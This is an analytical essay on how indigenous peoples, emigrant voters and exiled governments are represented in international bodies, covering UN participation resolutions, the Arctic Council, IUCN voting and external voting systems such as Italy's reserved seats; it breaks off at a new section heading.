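The UN groups indigenous peoples into seven "sociocultural regions": Africa; Asia; Central and South America and the Caribbean; the Arctic; Eastern Europe, Russia and Central Asia; North America; and the Pacific. Each region has one of the Permanent Forum's eight indigenous-nominated seats, and the eighth rotates among the first three regions listed. As in a system of one state, one vote, seats don't follow population. Asia has most of the world's indigenous people by the ILO's count but only one or two of the eight seats, while the Arctic always has one seat for well under a million people.

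Both governments and indigenous peoples may ask the Expert Mechanism for a country engagement, in which its members advise on a law or help the two sides negotiate. A mission needs the government's cooperation, so an unwilling government can usually prevent one. The Yaqui people of Mexico used this procedure to seek the return of a ceremonial deer head from a Swedish museum, and Sweden returned it in 2023. More recently, members went to Brazil to examine how the state protects peoples who choose to live in isolation.

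The Expert Mechanism "may not adopt resolutions or decisions", as its chair reminded participants in July 2026. The Permanent Forum can make recommendations, but the Economic and Social Council, whose 54 members are all states, must approve any decision it proposes. Neither body can recognize a people, rule on a complaint or bind a government. Their influence therefore depends on whether someone with authority takes up their proposals.

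In 2016 the Permanent Forum recommended an international year of indigenous languages. The General Assembly agreed within months and chose 2019, then proclaimed a decade of indigenous languages from 2022 to 2032. Neither proclamation obliges governments to teach a language or pay for an interpreter. In October 2025 the Human Rights Council was still urging governments to take concrete measures to carry out the decade's plan.

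The Permanent Forum has had less success in asking the parties to biodiversity and climate agreements to stop treating "indigenous peoples and local communities" as one category. It objects that a farming village may deserve a hearing but has no right to self-determination, so the joint label makes indigenous peoples look like one more interest group. In 2024 the parties to the biodiversity convention created a permanent body for both groups together, and the climate convention's equivalent still has both in its name. The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025) has since repeated its call. This request asks much more of governments than a year of languages did, because the wording of a treaty process affects who may claim rights under it, and the parties usually change it only by consensus.

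### The attempt to create a separate status

At the 2014 World Conference on Indigenous Peoples, governments committed to consider how indigenous peoples' own institutions could take part in UN meetings on issues affecting them. Two ambassadors and two legal scholars led the first negotiations. Their draft, *Enabling the participation of Indigenous Peoples’ representatives and institutions* (Sauer, Pobee and colleagues, 2017), became resolution 71/321, with "enabling" changed to the weaker "enhancing". The General Assembly adopted it without a vote in September 2017 (UN DESA, *GA adopts resolution on Participation of Indigenous Peoples at the UN*). The resolution created no new status. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report, called for more hearings, and encouraged the existing indigenous bodies to keep discussing the matter.

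The report came out in 2020 and the hearings ended in 2023. In September 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/328. The United Nations draft, *Enhancing the participation of Indigenous Peoples’ representatives and institutions* (2024), repeats the Article 18 right to take part through freely chosen representatives. Negotiations then continued under the ambassadors of the Bahamas and Namibia.

The Human Rights Council, which has 47 member states, moved faster. In September 2024 it let indigenous peoples' representatives speak in their own right for the first time, during its yearly discussions with the special rapporteur and the Expert Mechanism. The following month it extended this arrangement indefinitely in resolution 57/15, *Human rights and Indigenous Peoples* (2024).

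The Council also held two meetings in Geneva, in July and October 2024, on what a permanent status might look like. Kenneth Deer, a Mohawk delegate, recalled there that the League of Nations had refused to hear Deskaheh a century earlier. OHCHR and the meetings' organizers drew up a fairly complete design from the discussions:

- The Council would accredit a people or nation, not individuals, and its representatives would have to be accountable to it.
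- An independent body of indigenous members from the seven regions would decide on applications, by simple majority if it could not reach consensus.
- No state could veto an application, and an applicant who was refused would get reasons and could appeal.
- The body would look at signs such as recognition by other indigenous peoples, institutions of self-government, ties to land, common ancestry and language, without treating any of them as a fixed test.
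- Accredited peoples would have at least the speaking time and access that NGOs have.

The hardest question was whether a people would need its own state's recognition. At the first meeting, one state wanted to require it, while most other states and nearly all indigenous participants thought it could be relevant but never decisive. Another proposal was to add five government representatives to the accrediting body. Those present broadly supported the design, but one state pointed out that few governments had come to the first meeting.

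In October 2025 the UN Human Rights Council left most of the design undecided. In the final draft of its resolution, *Human rights and Indigenous Peoples* (2025), it agreed to continue discussions, "considering" the proposed principles, but only noted the talks about an accrediting body. The one definite gain was that, from September 2026, indigenous representatives could also join the Council's yearly panel on their rights.

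Participants were growing impatient by the Expert Mechanism's July 2026 session. A caucus of Asian indigenous peoples asked for a timetable, and a coalition of indigenous organizations wanted formal negotiations to finish within one to two years. The European Union also asked to move "from continued discussion towards concrete, practical and institutionally workable arrangements" in EEAS's *19th Session United Nations Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2026).

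### The vote of 31 August 2026

Six weeks later, the General Assembly took the opposite position, adopting draft resolution A/80/L.107 by 139 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. These figures come from an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record. In their statements, the United States said it had voted against the resolution, and Iran and New Zealand said they had abstained. New Zealand explained that it regards the Declaration as non-binding and that its own law, including its 1840 treaty with the Māori, sets the limits of its engagement with the Declaration.

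The recorded vote is weak evidence that support for indigenous participation has shrunk since 2017. The text had already passed a silence procedure, in which a draft goes forward unless a delegation objects by a deadline (IISD, 2026). The same afternoon, the Assembly also held a recorded vote on an international day for greening the planet, which passed 140 to 1 with 3 abstentions.

The resolution sets out a sequence of preparatory steps:

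| Step | When |
|---|---|
| The Secretary-General compiles existing practices and barriers to participation, such as language and cost | Before the 83rd session, which opens in September 2028 |
| The Assembly's president organizes a workshop of up to three days | Beside the Permanent Forum's 28th session, due in 2029 |
| The president appoints two government co-facilitators and two indigenous advisers | In the 84th or 85th session, so between September 2029 and September 2031 |

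The Assembly committed only to continue considering "possible further measures". New negotiators will start work at least 15 years after the 2014 promise, and they could take years to agree on anything. Even the preparatory steps are uncertain, because the UN Secretariat warned that it could carry them out only if it had the cash. It estimated their cost at about $310,000 over three years.

Guatemala, which has a large Maya population and supported the resolution, valued it for keeping the subject on the Assembly's agenda. That is a reasonable defence, since there may otherwise have been no text at all. But the list of barriers looks like a way to fill time, given that the Secretary-General reported on participation in 2020 and the UN human rights office surveyed practices across the UN again in 2024.

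### What governments objected to

The American delegate told the Assembly that the text was an attempt to give non-state entities "a quasi-sovereign status", and that true representation came through democratic institutions at home. The resolution gives nobody any status, so the first claim is wrong as a description, but it has some basis as a prediction. In 2024 Ghazali Ohorella of the International Indian Treaty Council had asked the Human Rights Council to give indigenous peoples all the participation rights of observer states. Many other indigenous participants had asked for observer status without a vote. The United States itself deals with more than 570 tribes as governments under its own law, so it accepts that such governments exist but objects to letting them into the UN.

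Even in a democracy, a small indigenous people has little say over its country's delegate in New York, because other voters outnumber its members. The argument that democracy at home already represents indigenous peoples does not account for this. Canada, speaking for 16 states including Brazil, Mexico and Norway, replied in effect that indigenous peoples should take part "as distinct peoples and rights holders", and that their participation made the UN's decisions more legitimate.

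Iran said it abstained because the UN is an organization of equal sovereign states and should act by consensus. But the General Assembly already has observers that are not states, and none of them can vote. Requiring consensus would also let any of the 193 member governments block the process.

Russia voted in favour, but insisted on a "key role" for states in selecting "genuine" indigenous representatives. It warned against politicized, foreign-funded groups that interfere in a country's affairs. Someone has to check that delegates speak for the people they claim to represent, and the Geneva design included such a check. Letting states do this conflicts with Article 18, which says indigenous peoples choose their representatives by their own procedures. State selection would also be dangerous for some indigenous people. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Expert Mechanism in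 July that at least 15% of the human rights defenders killed or forcibly disappeared between 2023 and 2025 were indigenous. A government that persecutes a people's leaders is unlikely to approve them as delegates.

India also voted in favour, then declared that the main provisions did not apply to it. Its delegate quoted the definition in Convention 169, which India has not ratified, and argued that all people living in India at independence, and their descendants, are indigenous. The argument has some merit under the part of the definition about colonization, since British rule did not replace India's population with settlers. But the delegate did not mention that the convention also covers tribal peoples, regardless of who arrived first, or that it treats self-identification as fundamental. Indonesia made a similar argument about its shared history of colonization, although its own law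 recognizes customary communities.

The Asian caucus had answered this argument in July, when its speaker said that a people does not cease to exist because its state refuses to recognize it. If accreditation required state recognition, India and China alone could shut out groups that probably make up nearly half of the 476 million indigenous people in the ILO's estimate.

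## Indigenous organizations seated beside states

While the UN postpones a decision on accrediting indigenous peoples, some international bodies already seat indigenous organizations beside governments. In the Arctic Council, a forum of the eight states with Arctic territory, these organizations have a right to be consulted but no vote. They can vote in the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members are governments and private associations.

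### The Ottawa Declaration

Canada proposed the Arctic Council. According to the Wilson Center, an American research institute, the idea came from Canada's Inuit leaders, in particular Mary Simon. Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States founded the council by signing the Ottawa Declaration on 19 September 1996. The declaration made those eight states the members and created a separate category, permanent participants, for indigenous organizations.

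To qualify, an organization must have a mostly indigenous Arctic constituency. It must also represent either one people living in more than one Arctic state or several peoples living in the same one. An organization for a single people inside a single state is therefore not eligible, however large that people is. Permanent participants must also be fewer than the members, so there can be at most seven. Six organizations have the status:

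| Permanent participant | Whom it represents | Where they live |
|---|---|---|
| Aleut International Association | Aleut | United States, Russia |
| Arctic Athabaskan Council | Athabaskan peoples | United States, Canada |
| Gwich'in Council International | Gwich'in | United States, Canada |
| Inuit Circumpolar Council | Inuit | United States, Canada, Greenland, Russia |
| RAIPON | About 40 peoples | Russia |
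| Saami Council | Sámi | Finland, Norway, Russia, Sweden |

About 500,000 of the Arctic's roughly four million inhabitants, or one in eight, are indigenous. Their organizations send six of the Arctic Council's 14 delegations (43%), but these delegations cannot vote.

The signatories limited their concessions by barring the council from dealing with military security and stating in a footnote that the word "peoples" has no implications for rights under international law. The drafters of Convention 169 had included a similar disclaimer.

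### What full consultation means

The Ottawa Declaration promises permanent participants "active participation and full consultation" without defining either. The rules of procedure, which the Arctic Council (2013) revised at a meeting in Kiruna, Sweden, are more specific:

| Matter | Permanent participants | The eight states |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | May attend all of them | May attend all of them, and their heads of delegation may also meet privately |
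| Agenda of ministers' meetings | May propose items | Adopt the agenda |
| Projects | May propose them | Approve them |
| Debate | May raise points of order | May raise points of order |
| Decisions | Have a right to consultation | Decide by consensus |
| New permanent participants | Receive a copy of the application | Decide, and any one state can keep the application off the agenda |
| Changes to the rules | No part in the decision | Decide |

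The rules set no minimum time for consultation, do not require states to respond to the advice they receive, and provide no remedy if states skip consultation. Six states form a quorum for a meeting of ministers or senior officials, even if no indigenous delegation attends.

Permanent participants in the Arctic Council rank well above observers. China is an observer, so its delegates may speak in the council's working groups only after the states and permanent participants, and only if the chair allows it. The Inuit Circumpolar Council, a permanent participant that represents about 180,000 people according to DDRN's *Comparison of Permanent Participants* (2026), therefore speaks before China, which has a population of 1.4 billion.

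Consensus also makes persuasion more useful than under majority voting. An indigenous delegation can stop a proposal by convincing only one of eight governments, though to get its own proposal adopted it must make sure that none of them objects.

### Influence, money and staff

In the Belfer Center's *Revitalizing the Arctic Council* (2026), David Balton, who used to lead the American delegation, and Stirling Haig argue that the Arctic Council gives indigenous representatives more influence over regional decisions than any other circumpolar body. They think this is partly because government officials rotate in and out of Arctic work, while indigenous representatives stay and remember what the council has tried before. DDRN's *Whose Arctic?* adds that states and permanent participants drew up the Arctic Council's strategic plan for 2021 to 2030 together. The Inuit Circumpolar Council also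 co-leads a project on involving indigenous communities in decisions about shipping and other marine activities.

This evidence shows that indigenous organizations do much of the council's work, but not how much they change the results. Balton's opinion is well informed, but he helped run the council for years. A jointly written plan could contain only what the governments already wanted.

Lack of money limits what the organizations can do with their rights. The council has six working groups and approved 41 projects for 2025 to 2027, so an organization with a small office has to choose which to follow. Balton and Haig report that permanent participants struggle to find enough funding, and they recommend that member states and observers provide more. That would help, but it could also make the organizations more dependent on the governments they are supposed to advise.

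Governments can also discuss a subject in a forum where indigenous organizations have no seat. In 2008 the five states with coasts on the Arctic Ocean met without indigenous representatives to agree on how to govern it. The Inuit Circumpolar Council responded with its own declaration on Arctic sovereignty in April 2009, according to The Nome Nugget's *The Table Is Ours*. Its Alaskan branch published an Arctic strategy in April 2026, after concluding that the American government's 2022 strategy had not meaningfully included it.

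### Suspension in 2022

On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the other seven states suspended their work in the Arctic Council, which Russia was then chairing. In June they restarted the projects that did not involve Russia, about 60% of the total. James Stotts, the head of the Inuit delegation, said that permanent participants were not part of the discussions on either decision. "We were notified after they made their decisions," he said in ArcticToday's *Arctic Council nations to resume limited cooperation — without Russia*. He added that Inuit disagreed about whether the council should reopen.

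The seven governments could fairly argue that, under the rules, they took no council decision, which would have required Russia's consent, and only stopped attending, as any government may. On that reading, the right to consultation did not cover the most important choice in the council's history. A vote would not have helped the indigenous organizations either, because it could not have made a government attend.

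The working groups, which include the permanent participants, have been meeting again online since 2024, but ministers and senior officials still do not meet. Online meetings are especially hard for remote Arctic communities with poor connections. Vladislav Maslennikov, a Russian foreign ministry official, described the situation in much the same way in Sputnik's *West's Actions Seriously Harm Arctic Council* (2026), so Russian and American accounts agree on the facts, if not on who is to blame. Greenland's foreign minister, Múte Bourup Egede, now leads the chairmanship, according to Ophaug's *Greenland reflects on 30 years shaping Arctic cooperation* (2026). Greenland's people are mostly Inuit, but the member state is the Kingdom of Denmark.

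Indigenous representatives have kept up more personal contact than governments have. Norway, which held the chair from 2023 to 2025, arranged separate meetings with the permanent participants several times a year, sometimes with all six in the same room. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in September 2026 that those still meeting in person were mainly indigenous representatives.

RAIPON, the Russian organization, attended those meetings too, although critics deny that it still speaks for indigenous people. According to The Barents Observer's *Call for Arctic Council to include Russian Indigenous groups in exile*, Kremlin loyalists took over its board in 2013, and in 2022 it declared support for the war. Dmitri Berezhkov, a member of a committee of indigenous exiles, says he and his colleagues told Arctic Council officials that RAIPON had lost its legitimacy. The officials replied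 that the war was no reason to change the council's structure. Norway's foreign ministry said exiles could apply to join meetings.

The council can suspend an observer, but its rules contain no procedure for removing a permanent participant, and Russia could block any decision to remove one. The peoples RAIPON represents therefore suffer a form of misattribution even though an indigenous organization holds the seat. Checking an organization's mandate only at admission does not protect the people it represents if a government later takes control of it.

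### One seat for a people in four states

The Sámi are a minority in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, so four governments speak for them in the UN General Assembly. Those governments also sit in the Arctic Council, but there the Saami Council, a federation of Sámi associations, can present one position for Sámi in all four countries. It is eligible for its seat because it represents one people in several Arctic states, so the borders that weaken the Sámi elsewhere help them here. The Saami Council has no vote, however, and still has to persuade governments that answer mostly to people who are not Sámi.

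War between states can interrupt even this arrangement. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Saami Council and the Inuit Circumpolar Council both stressed the need for cooperation and feared that states were once again threatening their peoples' unity, according to *Is It Possible to Continue Cooperating with Russia in the Arctic Council?* in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. *Arctic Indigenous Leaders*, in High North News, reports that the Saami Council continued its fieldwork while it waited to reach its Russian partners.

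It can also be unclear who should fill a shared seat. Sámi in Norway, Sweden and Finland elect their own parliaments, which are separate from the Saami Council. A similar question remained open after the UN biodiversity conference in Yerevan ended on 30 October 2026. Eye on the Arctic's *Sámi Parliament in Finland wants clearer Arctic Indigenous representation after COP17* (2026) reports the Finnish Sámi parliament's complaint that new rules for a UN biodiversity body do not settle how Sámi and Inuit will choose their representatives. A single seat for the whole Arctic would represent each people across state borders, but Sámi and Inuit would have to share it.

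### Votes in IUCN

The members of IUCN, best known for its Red List of threatened species, set policy at a World Conservation Congress, normally held every four years. At the 2016 congress in Hawaii, they voted to create a membership category for indigenous peoples' organizations (IUCN 2016). IUCN's *Establishment of an elected Indigenous Councillor position* (2021) calls this the first reform of its membership structure in 70 years.

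IUCN places governments and their agencies in category A, NGOs in category B and indigenous peoples' organizations in category C. Each member state has three votes. IUCN's *Guidelines for the speaking and voting system* (2021) explains that a motion normally needs a simple majority of the votes cast in category A and another of those cast in B and C combined. Amending the Statutes, IUCN's constitution, takes two-thirds of each. Neither governments nor non-governmental members can therefore pass a motion without enough votes from the other group.

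Indigenous organizations do not have a veto of their own, because IUCN counts their votes together with those of the NGOs:

indigenous share of the half = indigenous votes ÷ (NGO votes + indigenous votes)

NGOs greatly outnumber indigenous organizations in IUCN. With illustrative figures of 1,000 NGO votes and 30 indigenous votes, the indigenous share would be 2.9%. If all 30 voted the same way, they would decide the result in their half only when between 48.6% and 51.5% of the NGO votes were in favour, and they would decide nothing in the government half. National populations no longer dilute the indigenous vote, but conservation groups now outvote indigenous organizations, and some of those groups have supported parks that restrict how indigenous people use their land.

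IUCN's admission rules protect indigenous organizations better than the Arctic Council's do. IUCN's elected council decides on applications. Ten voting members can appeal a decision, but reversing it takes two-thirds of the votes among both governmental and non-governmental members, so no single government can keep an indigenous organization out.

Cases in which indigenous votes changed a result are hard to find, and a combined vote total for categories B and C does not show whether those votes made the difference. Mongabay's *IUCN to create new category of membership for indigenous peoples organizations* (2016) reports that indigenous leaders praised a motion that called on businesses to keep damaging industry out of protected areas and stressed indigenous peoples' right to free, prior and informed consent. But the same congress created the new category, so the motion owed its success to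 allies. Before the 2025 congress, IUCN (2025) put 97 motions to an electronic vote, which spares small organizations the cost of travelling to vote on them.

The best documented gain came in 2021, when the IUCN congress created an elected seat for an indigenous councillor. Indigenous members had already agreed on a joint strategy that included a larger role in running IUCN. They had only a few dozen votes, so the change needed broad support from governments and NGOs. Membership probably helped indigenous organizations more by giving them a reason to organize and a right to submit proposals than by giving them votes.

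### Equal numbers in the climate convention

The UN climate convention's Facilitative Working Group, which runs a programme on the knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities, has as many indigenous members as government members. Its 14 members serve for three years, according to the convention secretariat's guide to the group (UNFCCC, 2026). Seven come from governments: one for each of the five UN regional groups, one for small island states and one for the least developed countries. Indigenous peoples appoint the other seven, one for each of the UN's sociocultural regions.

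This equality has a narrow scope. In the decision that prepared the way for the group, the climate conference specified that it "would not be a negotiating body" (United Nations, 2017). Governments negotiate climate agreements in separate sessions. In a later decision, reproduced in Gender Climate Tracker's *Local Communities and Indigenous Peoples Platform*, they asked the secretariat to explore ways for the group's indigenous members to take part in those sessions.

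Even the equal split may not last, because governments have asked for advice on adding at least three members for local communities and an equal number for governments. With three of each, indigenous peoples would have 7 of 20 seats, or 35% instead of 50%, while governments would keep half. This somewhat supports the Permanent Forum's objection to treating indigenous peoples and local communities as one category.

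### Why states agreed

The Arctic Council has few member states, which probably made it easier to agree on seating indigenous organizations. But small membership can't explain every case, because IUCN has dozens of member states and nearly every country belongs to the climate convention. The bodies' narrow subject matter explains more, since none of them deals with war or borders. Still, the Arctic Council's mandate is broad, covering any common Arctic issue except military security.

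All three bodies leave binding decisions to governments. IUCN's motions do not bind its members, and the Facilitative Working Group does not negotiate. Arctic states negotiated three binding agreements through the Arctic Council, on search and rescue, oil pollution and scientific cooperation, but only the states are parties. Still, most General Assembly resolutions are not binding either, yet governments there have delayed a separate status for indigenous peoples for more than a decade.

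A better explanation is that these arrangements take away little of the control governments already had. Permanent participants cannot block a consensus, and a new indigenous member of IUCN dilutes the votes of NGOs, not those of states. The United States, which voted against the General Assembly's August 2026 resolution, has sat beside indigenous organizations in the Arctic Council for thirty years. Observer status without a vote would not reduce governments' voting power at the UN, but it could strengthen claims to self-determination across the world. The signatories in the Arctic had ruled out that implication in a footnote.

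## Votes for citizens living abroad

External voting lets citizens living abroad take part in their country's elections. Many emigrants can vote this way, which gives them some influence over a government that has weight in global decisions. The Sámi and Inuit delegations in the Arctic Council, by contrast, speak for their peoples across borders but cannot vote in the Council.

A diaspora is a population that lives outside a country but has ties to it through birth, descent or loyalty. External voting is open only to members of a diaspora who hold the country's citizenship. It excludes emigrants who gave up that citizenship to acquire another, and descendants who never held it. Kurds from Turkey who live in Germany can vote in Turkish elections if they are still Turkish citizens, but there is no Kurdish state whose elections they could vote in.

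The size of the excluded group is unknown. *Democracy on the move* (2025), a report by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports elections, cites a UN estimate of 304 million international migrants in 2024, or 3.7% of the world's population. But that figure includes children and people who have given up their original citizenship, and it leaves out citizens who were born abroad and still live there.

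### Home districts and reserved seats

Most countries that allow voting from abroad add the votes to ordinary districts at home. India, Britain and the United States use the district where the voter last lived, while Poland counts all votes from abroad in central Warsaw. Emigrants choose among the same candidates as residents, and their influence grows with their turnout. Other countries, including France, Italy, Portugal and Tunisia, reserve seats in the legislature for members elected by citizens abroad. The law usually fixes the number of these seats, so higher turnout does not give emigrants more of them.

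International IDEA found that 52 of 216 countries and territories offered no way to vote from abroad in 2025, and that at least 21 reserved seats for voters abroad. In early 2026 its *Voting from Abroad Database* listed 131 places that allowed voting from abroad in legislative elections and 92 in presidential ones. Subtracting the 21 from the 131 leaves about 110 that count these votes in ordinary districts, but this figure is rough because many entries date from 2007.

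A legal right to vote from abroad can also be hard or impossible to use. India lets only a few groups, such as government employees, vote by post. Other Indians abroad must travel to their home district to vote, and only 2,958 did so in the 2024 general election. Ghana has not implemented its law on external voting. Samoa has no external voting, although most of its citizens live abroad.

### Italy's eight deputies

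Italians abroad first elected their own members of parliament in 2006. Since a constitutional reform in 2020, they have had eight seats in the Chamber of Deputies and four in the Senate. Voters in Italy elect the other 392 deputies, according to the Camera dei deputati's *Elezioni politiche 25 settembre 2022* (2022). The figures below for voters abroad come from Tarli Barbieri's *Il voto degli italiani all'estero alla prova delle elezioni del 2022* (2022). Those for voters in Italy come from Istituto Ixè's *Elezioni politiche 25 settembre 2022* (2024), which uses Interior Ministry data.

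| Chamber of Deputies, 2022 | Abroad | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Registered voters | 4,743,980 | 46,021,956 |
| People who voted | 1,249,996 | 29,412,632 |
| Turnout | 26.35% | 63.91% |
| Deputies | 8 | 392 |
| Registered voters per deputy | 592,998 | 117,403 |
| Votes cast per deputy | 156,250 | 75,032 |

There were 5.05 times as many registered voters per deputy abroad as at home, but only 2.08 times as many votes cast per deputy, because turnout was 2.43 times as high at home (5.05 ÷ 2.43 = 2.08).

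Italians abroad would have had eight deputies however many of them voted, so their low turnout gave each voter a larger share of those seats but gained the group nothing. Turnout abroad would have had to fall to about 12.7% for a vote there to count as much as one at home.

Italians abroad were 9.3% of all registered voters and cast 4.1% of the votes, but they elected 2% of the deputies. If Italy had counted their votes in home districts, they would have had roughly 4.1% of the influence at the same turnout, and more at a higher one. Reserved seats therefore guarantee Italians abroad representation but roughly halve the weight of their votes.

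These comparisons are inexact because the register includes people who have died or whom officials cannot trace, so real turnout abroad is probably higher than 26%. The register also includes descendants of old emigrant families who enrolled mainly to get an Italian passport. Turnout was 38.9% in 2006. By 2022 the number of registered voters had grown by 75%, but the number who voted had risen by only 19%.

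Italy also divides its voters abroad into four regions, each with at least one deputy and one senator. In 2022 the Europe region had one deputy for about 1,063,000 Italian residents, while North and Central America had one for about 253,000. The guaranteed seats protect small communities, as equal votes in the General Assembly protect small states, but they give Italians in Europe less weight per person.

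### France, Moldova and Cabo Verde

France also gives its voters abroad less weight per person than voters at home. *Comparing the Election Systems for Overseas Constituency Representatives in Multiple Countries* (2024), a study of eight countries, finds that French voters abroad have slightly under 2% of the seats in the lower house, a share similar to that of Italian voters abroad. They have also had 12 senators since 1983, according to ACE Project's *Political representation for external voters*. Emigrants elect a council whose elected members choose these senators, so only a few emigrants vote for them directly.

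Participation has also moved in opposite directions in the two countries. International IDEA reports that the share of French emigrants who vote has risen over two decades, but France is still among the ten countries with the lowest turnout among voters registered abroad.

In most countries, votes from abroad are too few to matter except in a close election. Among 210 national elections between 2002 and 2025, their share was largest in the second round of Moldova's 2024 presidential election, at 19.5%. Maia Sandu won that round although her opponent narrowly led among voters inside Moldova. When 19.5% of votes come from abroad, a candidate who wins 80% of them needs only about 43% of the votes at home for a majority.

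Cabo Verde, an island state off West Africa, has a diaspora perhaps twice as large as its resident population. Its emigrants elect six of the 72 members of parliament and also vote for president, and their votes were decisive in the presidential elections of 2001 and 2006. Votes from abroad are capped at a fifth of the votes cast at home, or a sixth of the total. Turnout abroad has always been too low for the cap to take effect, but Moldova's votes from abroad in 2024 would have exceeded it.

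### Turnout, cost and how emigrants vote

Emigrants vote at much lower rates than residents. In 38 elections in 2024, votes from abroad equalled an average of 13.2% of the emigrant population, while turnout was 61.5% of the voting-age population. Some of this difference is artificial, because not all emigrants are adults or citizens. In the 29 elections with data on registered voters, average turnout among them was much closer, at 55.3% abroad and 60.4% overall. The main obstacle therefore seems to come before polling day, although people who register are more likely to vote anyway.

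Many countries require emigrants to register well in advance. Voting in person may mean a long journey to an embassy, and refugees may be afraid to enter the embassy of a government that persecuted them. Postal voting avoids the journey but makes it harder to know who filled in the ballot. Tarli Barbieri reports an investigation into about 25,000 false ballots in Argentina. In 2022, Italy did not allow postal voting in 19 countries.

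Kosovo simplified registration and let emigrants vote at its embassies or send ballots to post office boxes in 22 countries. Its election commission reported a record turnout abroad of over 75% in 2025. The commission's contracts for transporting the ballots had collapsed, so officials carried them in government vehicles, often with a police escort.

The study of eight countries suggests that emigrants vote more where their votes carry more weight, but its evidence is weak. It reports 99.92% turnout among Croatians abroad, while International IDEA lists Croatia among the five countries with the lowest turnout abroad in 2024. The study also gives the same home turnout, 72.94%, for Croatia and Italy. Italian Interior Ministry figures confirm this number for Italy in 2018, so the Croatian figure may be a copying error.

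Good figures on the cost of voting from abroad are scarce. Postal voting is relatively cheap, while polling stations need staff, security and transport. Senegal opens polling stations in a foreign country only if at least 500 of its citizens there register, which saves money but leaves small communities without a vote.

Emigrants sometimes vote differently from residents. In Italy's 2022 election, the centre-left Democratic Party came first among voters abroad with 28.2%, ahead of the right's joint list with 26.0%, while the right won at home. A party that ran only abroad took 13.0% and won a seat in each chamber. A quarter of registered voters abroad took part, so the results may not reflect the views of the rest.

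Governments can also make voting easier for some citizens abroad than for others. In 2010, Hungary's Fidesz government offered citizenship to ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, most of whom had never lived in Hungary, and gave them the vote the next year. These new citizens, who overwhelmingly supported Fidesz, could vote by post, while emigrants born in Hungary had to vote in person. Votes from abroad have more often helped governing parties than hurt them, but in some countries emigrants favour the opposition.

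### Subjection or a stake

The case against external voting rests on the idea that laws are legitimate only if the people who must obey them have a say in making them. Philosophers call this the all-subjected principle, and Iseult Honohan, in a collection of essays by Bauböck, Carens and colleagues, treats it as the basis of democratic membership. Opponents of external voting add that people who do not have to obey a country's laws have no claim to that say, and that emigrants mostly live under another country's laws. Emigrants who vote can impose burdens on residents that they will not share.

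Emigrants can reply that they remain subject to some of their home country's most important laws. Its parliament can change the rules on who keeps a passport or receives a pension, and some states tax citizens abroad. Emigrants who return must obey all its laws. The argument also assumes that having to obey the law is the only ground for a vote, which its first premise does not establish. Even if residents have a right to vote for that reason, other people may have one for different reasons. Still, residents live with a government's decisions every day, so the emigrants' reply supports giving them some weight better than it supports giving them equal weight.

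The political theorist Rainer Bauböck bases membership on a stake in the community. A political community lasts longer than any one government, so its members have an interest in its future as well as its present laws, and emigrants can keep that interest after they leave. In *Stakeholder Citizenship*, Bauböck argues that everyone with a genuine stake in a polity's future should have access to its citizenship, and that states should generally accept dual citizenship. He applied this view to external voting in *Stakeholder Citizenship and Transnational Political Participation* (2007). In his sense, people have a stake if they depend on the state for long-term protection of their basic rights or have lived under its authority for a significant part of their lives. Being affected by its policies is not enough. A recent emigrant easily meets this test, but an emigrant's great-grandchild who has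 never lived in the country usually does not.

The most serious objection is that somebody has to decide whose stake is genuine. *Transnational Citizenship and Political Participation* (2011) calls this the "arbitrary demos problem", where the demos is the people entitled to vote. If the government decides, it can admit its supporters and make voting difficult for others, as Hungary did. Bauböck can answer that his criteria would exclude most of the voters Hungary added, and that a court could check how long someone had lived in a country. That is a good answer to Hungary's law, but existing voters and their representatives would still write the rule.

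Supporters of external voting also point to the money that emigrants send home, which is worth about 15% of Kosovo's economy. This argument is weaker because the payments are voluntary and mostly go to relatives, and because it would give poor emigrants less claim to a vote than rich ones.

The stakeholder view better explains why recent emigrants should have a vote, while the subjection argument supports limiting the combined weight of their votes, as reserved seats and Cabo Verde's cap both do. Neither argument shows whether an emigrant's vote should count for half as much as a resident's or a fifth as much.

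### Counted twice or not at all

A dual citizen who votes in two countries has only one vote in each election, so neither country's result counts her twice. But a global total that adds up citizens state by state does. Her share is the sum of two fractions:

share of a dual citizen = weight of state 1 ÷ people counted in state 1 + weight of state 2 ÷ people counted in state 2

In the invented world with three states, suppose that 1 million of A's 100 million residents are also citizens of B. If each state reports all its citizens, A reports 100 million, B 11 million and C 1 million, for a total of 112 million, although only 111 million people exist. The dual citizens have 1.79% of the weight instead of 0.90%, and everyone else loses slightly. The effect is much larger when states have equal votes. A resident of A who is a citizen of both A and C, which has only 1 million people, has about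 101 times the weight of a neighbour who is a citizen of A alone.

An emigrant with one citizenship can also be counted twice if the country of origin counts citizens and the new country counts residents. Outdated registers can have the same effect. Tarli Barbieri notes that many Italians who move abroad, especially from the south, never join the register of citizens abroad. Some may still appear as residents of an Italian town while another country counts them too.

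Counting each person once, where they usually live, would prevent this, but the host government would then hold all of an emigrant's weight, as it does in the Council of the EU. Splitting a dual citizen's weight equally between her two states would also keep the total correct, as long as someone could match her records in the two countries.

A stateless emigrant has no weight in a total based on citizenship. International IDEA's database lists Myanmar among the countries that allow voting from abroad, but stateless Rohingya in Bangladesh cannot vote this way. External voting normally needs a state that will register voters and count their ballots, although exiled Tibetans hold elections without one.

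## Governments in exile and the Unrepresented Nations and Peoples Organization

The Central Tibetan Administration organizes Tibetan exiles' elections from Dharamsala in northern India. It claims to represent a people without a recognized state, and no state recognizes it as a government. A government that an invasion or a coup has driven out of a recognized state is in a stronger position, because the state still has its vote at the UN and the dispute is only over who casts it. The Unrepresented Nations and Peoples Organization (UNPO) is an association that movements, parties and a few governments join on behalf of their peoples, and it does not govern anyone.

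Each of these claims raises the questions of who authorized the representative, who can remove that person, and who else claims the role. Recognition by other states does not answer them. In July 1945 Britain and the United States switched their recognition from the Polish government in London to one in Warsaw that the Soviet Union backed. Polish voters had no say in the switch, and the London government carried on without recognition until 1990.

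### Two contested seats at the UN

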